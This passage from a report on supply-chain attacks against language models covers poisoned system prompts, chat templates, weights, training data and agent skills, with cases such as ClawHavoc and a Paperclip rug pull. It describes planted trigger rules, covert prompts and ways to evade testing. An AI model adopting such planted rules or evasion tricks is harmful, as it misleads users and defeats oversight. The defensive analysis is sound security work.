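The key also creates a practical problem for the attacker, because it isn't in the published files and someone has to supply it when the program runs. An attacker who waits for strangers to download his wrapper has no obvious way to put a key on their computers. A malicious AgentSmith proxy could have changed answers without a key.

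### Comparing the four attacks

| | System prompt | Chat template | Weights | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | A place to publish text | A place to publish a model file | The ability to train a model and supply it to others | A way to get text into the training data |
| Cost | Almost nothing for a plain rule, about $2 by Pham and Le's estimate for a covert prompt | A short edit with standard tools | Further training of a model | Little for the writing, possibly a lot for getting it included |
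| People exposed | Adopters and the users of their applications | Users of that file and of anything built on it | Users of that model and of models built from it | Users of every model trained on the data |
| Can a person read the fault? | Yes, but a covert prompt doesn't reveal its effect | Yes, by opening the template inside the file | No | Yes in the data, but not in the finished model |
| Removal | Delete the prompt | Restore the original template | Replace or retrain the model | Retrain without the documents, or try more clean training |

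Of the four attacks, sharing a poisoned prompt requires the least access. Fogel and colleagues list system-prompt attacks as requiring control of the victim's deployment, but that applies only when the attacker alters a prompt already in use. An attacker who shares a prompt such as History Tutor doesn't need that control, because a teacher who copies it into her study assistant deploys it herself.

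A poisoned prompt reaches only the people who adopt it and their users, whereas poisoned training data could expose everyone who uses a popular model. But exposure does no harm until somebody sets off the trigger. In the first section's formula, a nonsense trigger gives data poisoning a huge *N* and an *a* close to zero, unless the attacker can get the trigger into the model's input, which Anthropic suggests he might do by placing it on web pages that the model retrieves. History Tutor has far fewer users, but they are likely to ask about elections. An attacker who wants to mislead history students might do better by reaching a few thousand of them than by reaching millions of people who never type the trigger.

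Deleting a poisoned prompt from a single application takes seconds and leaves the model unharmed. But everyone who copied the prompt has to suspect it and then delete their own copy, whereas a company that finds a backdoor in a model it hosts can replace the model for all its customers at once. A widely copied prompt could therefore be harder to eliminate than a backdoor in a hosted model.

Harmful instructions can also go undetected even when the text is readable. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) hid plain-language rules like the "cf" one in chat templates. They asked GPT-4o five times whether each of 40 poisoned templates contained harmful instructions, and it said yes in only 15 of the 200 answers.

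The rules in these templates were in plain English, without the strange wording of a covert prompt. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the method probably mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues had models check prompts one sentence at a time, the models found every "cf" rule. The program code surrounding a rule in a template may also make the rule harder to notice than in an ordinary prompt.

A covert poisoned prompt may stop working when the victim changes models, because the attacker tunes it to one model. A plain rule can keep working after the change. If the teacher switches to a better model, she gets rid of any backdoor in the old model's weights or template, but she will probably keep her History Tutor prompt and the rule in it. Poisoned web pages can also outlast a model, because a company may collect them again when it trains the next one.

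### Why checking the model doesn't help

Before using a model, a company can confirm that its copy matches the maker's release. The maker can search the training data for planted documents and test the finished model for backdoors. If the fault is in a prompt, the model can pass all of these checks because nothing is wrong with the model itself. The maker also can't test a prompt that a customer copies from a stranger after the tests are finished.

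A poisoned template is easier to check because there is an original to compare it with. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares the templates in two model files and shows any differences. Honest companies also customise templates, so a difference isn't proof of an attack, but reviewers can use it to decide where to look. This check isn't possible for History Tutor, which never had an honest original.

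Safety training can help when an instruction is harmful no matter who wrote it, as with the openly harmful agent skills in Qu and colleagues' tests, but it helps much less when the harm depends on the author's purpose.

Suppose a developer makes an alternate-history game in which the loser of the 2020 election became president. In her system prompt, she tells the model to treat this as true. The attacker could put the same sentence in History Tutor, and the model would receive the same words with the same role label.

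The rest of the prompt offers some clues about whether an instruction is malicious. Misstating an election result makes more sense in a game than in a tutoring session, and a company could train its models to treat instructions as suspect when they seem likely to mislead the user. But the attacker also writes the rest of the prompt, and he could describe his tutor as a game in text the student might never see.

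Making a model more suspicious of instructions can make it less useful. In Fogel and colleagues' agent tests, one defence added a warning to the prompt. This cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. Training might protect a model with less loss of usefulness than a warning, but businesses would still need models to follow unusual instructions that are legitimate.

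A covert prompt contains no suspicious instruction for the model to detect. It would be more relevant to train the model so that its factual answers are less sensitive to odd wording, and a misspelling or strange synonym couldn't change who it names as the winner of an election.

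## What the cases share and where the attack could be stopped

The last column of this table is a judgement about who had both the information and the power to act.

| Case | Upload | Who could read it | Attacker's gain | Experiment or incident | Who could have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Custom GPT with a "cf" rule | Chatbot with a planted rule | The builder and the store | Chosen answers on triggered inputs | Experiment | The store |
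| PARASITE | Prompt with no explicit rule | Anyone | False answers on one question | Experiment | Platform or user, by testing the right question |
| AgentSmith | Prompt with a hostile server address in its settings | Anyone who checked the settings | Keys, messages, control of answers | Flaw, no known attack | LangChain |
| LangSmith SDK flaw | Similar settings, fetched by a program | Anyone who checked the manifest | Keys, messages, planted instructions | Flaw, no known attack | LangChain or the developer |
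| Chatbots that collect personal data | Chatbot with a hidden prompt | The host | Personal details | Experiment | A store hosting such a chatbot |
| ClawHavoc | Skills with a malicious "prerequisite" | Anyone | Passwords and cryptocurrency wallets | Incident | ClawHub or the user |
| Paperclip copies on skills.sh | Genuine skills, altered later | Anyone | Cloud keys and passwords | Incident | The registry, or users who kept a reviewed version |
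| AIR's brand-landingpage | Skill that relied on an outside page | Anyone, but AIR could change the page | Email addresses | Test on real users | The collection's reviewers |
| money-radar | Skill that required referral links | Anyone | Commission | Incident | ClawHub or the user |
| Malaria statistics skill | Skill with a concealed false figure | Anyone who inspected the raw file | One false statistic | Unknown, possibly a test | The registry or the user |

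Nearly all of these attacks depend on someone adopting a stranger's work because its description or reputation looks good. People trust the work more when it is popular. The Paperclip copies reached a trending list, and AIR's skill was in a well-regarded collection. But an install count only measures how many people installed something, and each of them may have assumed that somebody else had checked it.

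Ratings are little better when the fault appears only under certain conditions. In the first section's invented example, 10,000 people use History Tutor, 100 get the false answer and 50 believe it, so only the other 50 have a reason to complain. If all 50 give one star instead of five, the average rating falls by 0.02.

People and scanners also tend to treat text as harmless. Security tools that look for malicious code did not flag AIR's skill or the poisoned chat templates, where the harm came from ordinary sentences.

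The cases differ most in the attacker's goal, which was credentials or money in the confirmed incidents. Almost all the cases of planted false answers come from experiments.

### What a platform could check

A platform can catch a plainly worded rule once for all its users. Checking prompts sentence by sentence worked well in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it produced too many false alarms for a large store to investigate. Instead of investigating every alarm itself, the platform could show people the flagged sentences before they download a prompt. A teacher who sees "this prompt has a special instruction for questions about elections" can decide whether to download it.

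A single review at upload would have missed the Paperclip copies, which were clean when skills.sh first listed them. ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, calls this a rug pull. According to PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces ATLAS entries, the attacker publishes a legitimate package and releases a malicious version once enough people use it.

The platform therefore has to review every change before it reaches users. This is easier than reviewing a whole prompt, because the reviewer can read only what changed. If an attacker replaced an honest History Tutor with a version from a PARASITE search, the reviewer would see sensible words replaced by misspellings and odd synonyms, which an honest author has little reason to introduce.

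AIR would have avoided this review too, because it changed an outside page rather than the skill. A platform could save a copy of any page that a skill tells the agent to obey, and review that copy as part of the upload. Refusing all such links would be simpler, but it would block legitimate skills that point to current documentation.

Checking authors' identities would make bans harder to evade and let the platform examine everything else a dishonest author had published, but it would do less to prevent impersonation. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of a security nonprofit's list of risks for language-model applications, describes attackers who take over a supplier's account on a model repository or create a similar account. In one scenario, an attacker exploits the removal of a model called WizardLM by publishing a malicious fake under the same name. Karli's copy of Paperclip used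 much the same method. A platform could hold an upload for review when its name closely resembles the name of another author's popular product.

A platform that records who installed an upload could notify those users when it removes the upload, because removal doesn't delete their copies.

### Why random testing finds so little

Platforms and users can also run a prompt and examine its answers. Suppose the fault affects a share *q* of questions. One random question misses it with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The probability that the tests find it is therefore

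1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the fault affects one question in a thousand (*q* = 0.001), 1,000 tests have a 63% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. For small values of *q*, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/*q* tests, so a fault ten times rarer takes about 30,000.

This calculation assumes that the prompt always produces the false answer on a target question and that the tester always recognises it. If each happens half the time, the effective rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00025. The same 1,000 tests then have a 22% chance of finding the fault, and a 95% chance requires about 12,000 tests.

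The fault is hard to recognise because models also make ordinary mistakes. A model that gets 10% of questions wrong would produce about 300 errors in 3,000 tests, of which about three would come from the attack. The tester could look only at answers that change when she adds the prompt, but benign prompts change answers too. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, giving a model a system prompt tuned for another model changed its answer on 9.6% of items. At that rate, she would still have about 290 answers to examine.

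A published set of test questions would be even easier to defeat. OWASP warns that people can fine-tune models to pass published benchmarks, and recommends testing a model on the uses planned for it. An attacker could similarly make a prompt pass the platform's test by including the test questions among his benign questions. The platform would do better to keep its questions private and replace them regularly.

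### Testing the likely targets

A tester can improve her odds by guessing what an attacker would want to lie about. She might ask a history tutor about elections, wars and atrocities, or a health assistant about vaccines and drug doses. If the fault affects one in 20 of the questions she chooses, instead of one in a thousand, she needs only 59 tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

The attacker can't easily avoid this, because users are unlikely to ask the target question unless it fits the prompt's subject.

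She should also ask each question in several ways, because covert prompts often work on only some wordings. If a prompt works on half of all wordings, five wordings chosen independently will all miss the fault only about 3% of the time.

Obscure targets remain hard to find. A reviewer testing a health-statistics skill might check a dozen well-known figures and never ask about malaria in Nigeria. An attacker could also choose a local candidate or a small company unknown to the reviewer. A trigger such as "cf" or "please answer precisely" doesn't depend on the subject, so questions about sensitive subjects won't set it off. The tests can also miss faults that appear only late in a conversation or on a different model. And if the prompt sends questions to the attacker's server, the server could return correct answers for the first few weeks.

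### What users can do for themselves

Reading the prompt is still the easiest way to catch a malicious rule that is stated openly. The reader should open the raw file if she can, since the normal view may hide part of the text, and look closely for sentences that single out a topic, require a link or send the model elsewhere for instructions. She also has to check the answers in any worked examples.

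Once she has reviewed a prompt, she can pin it, which means she keeps using that exact version even if the author later changes it. She can do this by saving the text in her own file, and a program can do it by requesting a specific version from a hub. Pinning would have protected anyone who reviewed the Paperclip skills in the first week and kept those copies.

Pinning also keeps any fault she missed, and it doesn't cover outside pages like AIR's. She should repeat her tests when she changes models, even if the prompt stays the same, because a rule that failed on a weak model might work on a stronger one.

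Many users could avoid the problem by writing their own short prompt. The teacher might write, "You are a patient history tutor for 15-year-olds. Explain causes, then ask one question to check understanding." That covers much of what attracted her to History Tutor and contains no text written by a stranger.

She can still borrow ideas from shared prompts if she puts them in her own words. Rewriting a prompt removes a planted rule if she notices the rule and leaves it out. It would probably disrupt a covert prompt too, because the attack depends on particular wording, but Pham and Le tested only spelling correction, a much lighter edit. Rewriting is less attractive for a long prompt that somebody has refined over months, because she may lose the details that make it work.

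If she does use a stranger's prompt, she can compare answers with and without it on sensitive subjects. She would ask the same ten election questions with History Tutor and with the plain model, each in a fresh conversation, then repeat any pair whose answers differ in substance, because a model's answers vary somewhat by chance.

This comparison also works for questions with no correct answer. If the plain model declines to recommend a candidate and History Tutor recommends one, the prompt has changed behavior that the teacher never asked to change. A student using a finished chatbot can't remove its prompt, but she can ask an ordinary assistant the same question. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than disagreement, since both may share an error unrelated to the prompt.

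### What a model provider can see and refuse

A model provider receives the system prompts of all its customers. If it saw the same long text from hundreds of unrelated customers, it could infer that they had copied it from a public source and test it for all of them.

When a repository removes a prompt, it could share the prompt's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The provider could compare these hashes with those of its customers' prompts and warn anyone still using a removed version. This would expose less of a company's confidential prompt than having staff read it, but the comparison would miss customers who had edited their copy, because changing even one letter produces a different hash.

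The provider can warn about a prompt more freely than it can refuse one, because a blanket refusal would also break legitimate uses such as the alternate-history game in the previous section. A warning when a developer first uses the prompt would take the game's author a few seconds to read and could keep the false answer from reaching the teacher's class.

A provider could prevent system prompts from making a model give false information on a few subjects, such as voting dates. Fiction about those subjects would then need a label visible to the user. Either measure would help only against rules stated plainly in the prompt.

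Checking the answers could catch covert prompts too. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* recommends having an independent system inspect a model's output rather than relying on instructions in the prompt. If the checker answered the question afresh without the shared prompt, the attacker's wording could not influence it. A developer could run this check herself, but doing so for every question would roughly double the cost, so it makes most sense for sensitive subjects.

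A provider can't do any of this for open models that people run on their own computers. It also can't protect an answer that an AgentSmith proxy alters after the model generates it.

### What a signature proves

An author can digitally sign a prompt with a private key that only she holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signer had the private key and that the text hasn't changed since she signed it. This would reveal changes an attacker made to an honest author's prompt on a server or on its way to the user.

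Signing prompts would not stop the History Tutor attack, because the attacker can sign his own prompt. A valid signature would correctly show that he published it and that nobody has changed it, but not whether he was honest. Signing also fails if someone steals an author's key, because the thief's version then carries the real author's signature.

A program that accepts anything signed by the same author will accept a rug pull, because the author signs the malicious version too. Pinning a hash makes the program reject the new text until someone approves it.

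A reviewer could add a second signature to record that she examined a particular version. This would give the adopter more information than the author's signature does, but it would only be as reliable as the review. The reviewers of AIR's skill, for example, could have signed it in good faith.

Signatures are still useful after someone discovers an attack, because they link the author's other uploads to the same key and so help the platform's operators find what else to examine. OWASP recommends signing and file hashes for models because model cards, the descriptions that accompany shared models, do not guarantee where a model came from. A prompt's description does not guarantee the prompt's origin either.

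### What OWASP and MITRE say about third-party prompts

OWASP's guidance on shared prompts is split between two lists. The 2026 edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications, which OWASP (2026) describes as drawing on thousands of real incidents, ranks Supply Chain fourth. The 2025 Supply Chain entry discusses models, data and adapters (small add-ons that modify a model) but does not mention shared prompts. For the 2026 edition, SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* again lists third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts.

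The list's entry on hidden prompts, Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage), covers the opposite problem, in which outsiders extract a company's own instructions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the advice to assume that people can discover this material. The entry on prompt injection is closer because, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), it covers input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, as History Tutor does. But defences that separate a trusted system prompt from untrusted content would treat History Tutor as trusted.

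In December, OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for AI agents that does include prompts. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* lists prompt templates among the supply-chain components in its fourth entry, next to tools, plugins and model files, and notes that agents fetch many of them while running. The recommended controls include signing prompts, keeping an inventory of components and using curated registries.

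According to Invicti, the first list covers models used as components of an application, and the second covers models that act through tools. The division matters because the teacher's study assistant belongs under the first, but the explicit mention of prompt templates is in the second. A developer who followed OWASP's advice to read both lists would find that mention.

Planted false answers also overlap with Misinformation, seventh on the 2026 list. Respan reports that OWASP based three-quarters of its ranking on a community vote and the rest on 6,639 classified incidents. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Most of the misinformation incidents may not have involved an attacker, but the gap suggests that security specialists underestimate the harm from wrong answers in general.

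OWASP's *Development-time threats* gives companies the most practical advice. It treats system prompts as "behaviour-shaping assets" and recommends restricting who can edit them, keeping a version history and checking the running prompt against the approved one. It also recommends that different people write, review and deploy each prompt, and that someone test it against adversarial scenarios before release. These steps mainly protect a good prompt from later tampering. For a copied prompt, the independent review and the tests matter most, because the approved version may already be malicious.

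MITRE's guidance has a similar gap. The general ATLAS entry, *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, lists hardware, data, software and the model. A more specific entry, *AI Agent Tool*, covers poisoned tools, which can carry malicious code or instructions that manipulate an agent. That describes many malicious skills, but it doesn't cover a text-only prompt for an ordinary chatbot, because such a prompt isn't a tool.

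ATLAS also includes a case study, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, of a researcher who shared a poisoned skill for ClawdBot, an earlier name for OpenClaw, to demonstrate a supply-chain attack. It is dated January 26, 2026, five days before attackers began the mass uploads to ClawHub. PromptRiskDB lists no defence against the technique of publishing poisoned tools, although this may be a gap in the site's own data.

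Published research on defences also has gaps. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security by the part of the system involved and how long an attack takes to appear, and found no published defence for seven of the 28 combinations. One of the seven covers attacks that arrive through shared tools and persist across sessions, which would include a skill that writes instructions into an agent's memory. Chu did the sorting alone. The survey also leaves out most industry work, so companies may already have defences that it does not count.
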